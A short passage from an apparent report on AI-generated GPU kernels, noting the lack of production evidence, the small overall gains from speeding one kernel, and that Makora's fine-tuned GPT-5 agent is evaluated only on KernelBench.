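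There is little evidence from production, and none of these training studies measures the time saved in a working product. That saving can be small, since doubling the speed of a kernel that accounts for a tenth of a system's running time saves only 5% overall. Liu and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that models couldn't yet produce kernels for production entirely on their own. Makora uses its fine-tuned GPT-5 in its commercial agent, but Tehrani and colleagues evaluate that agent only on KernelBench.
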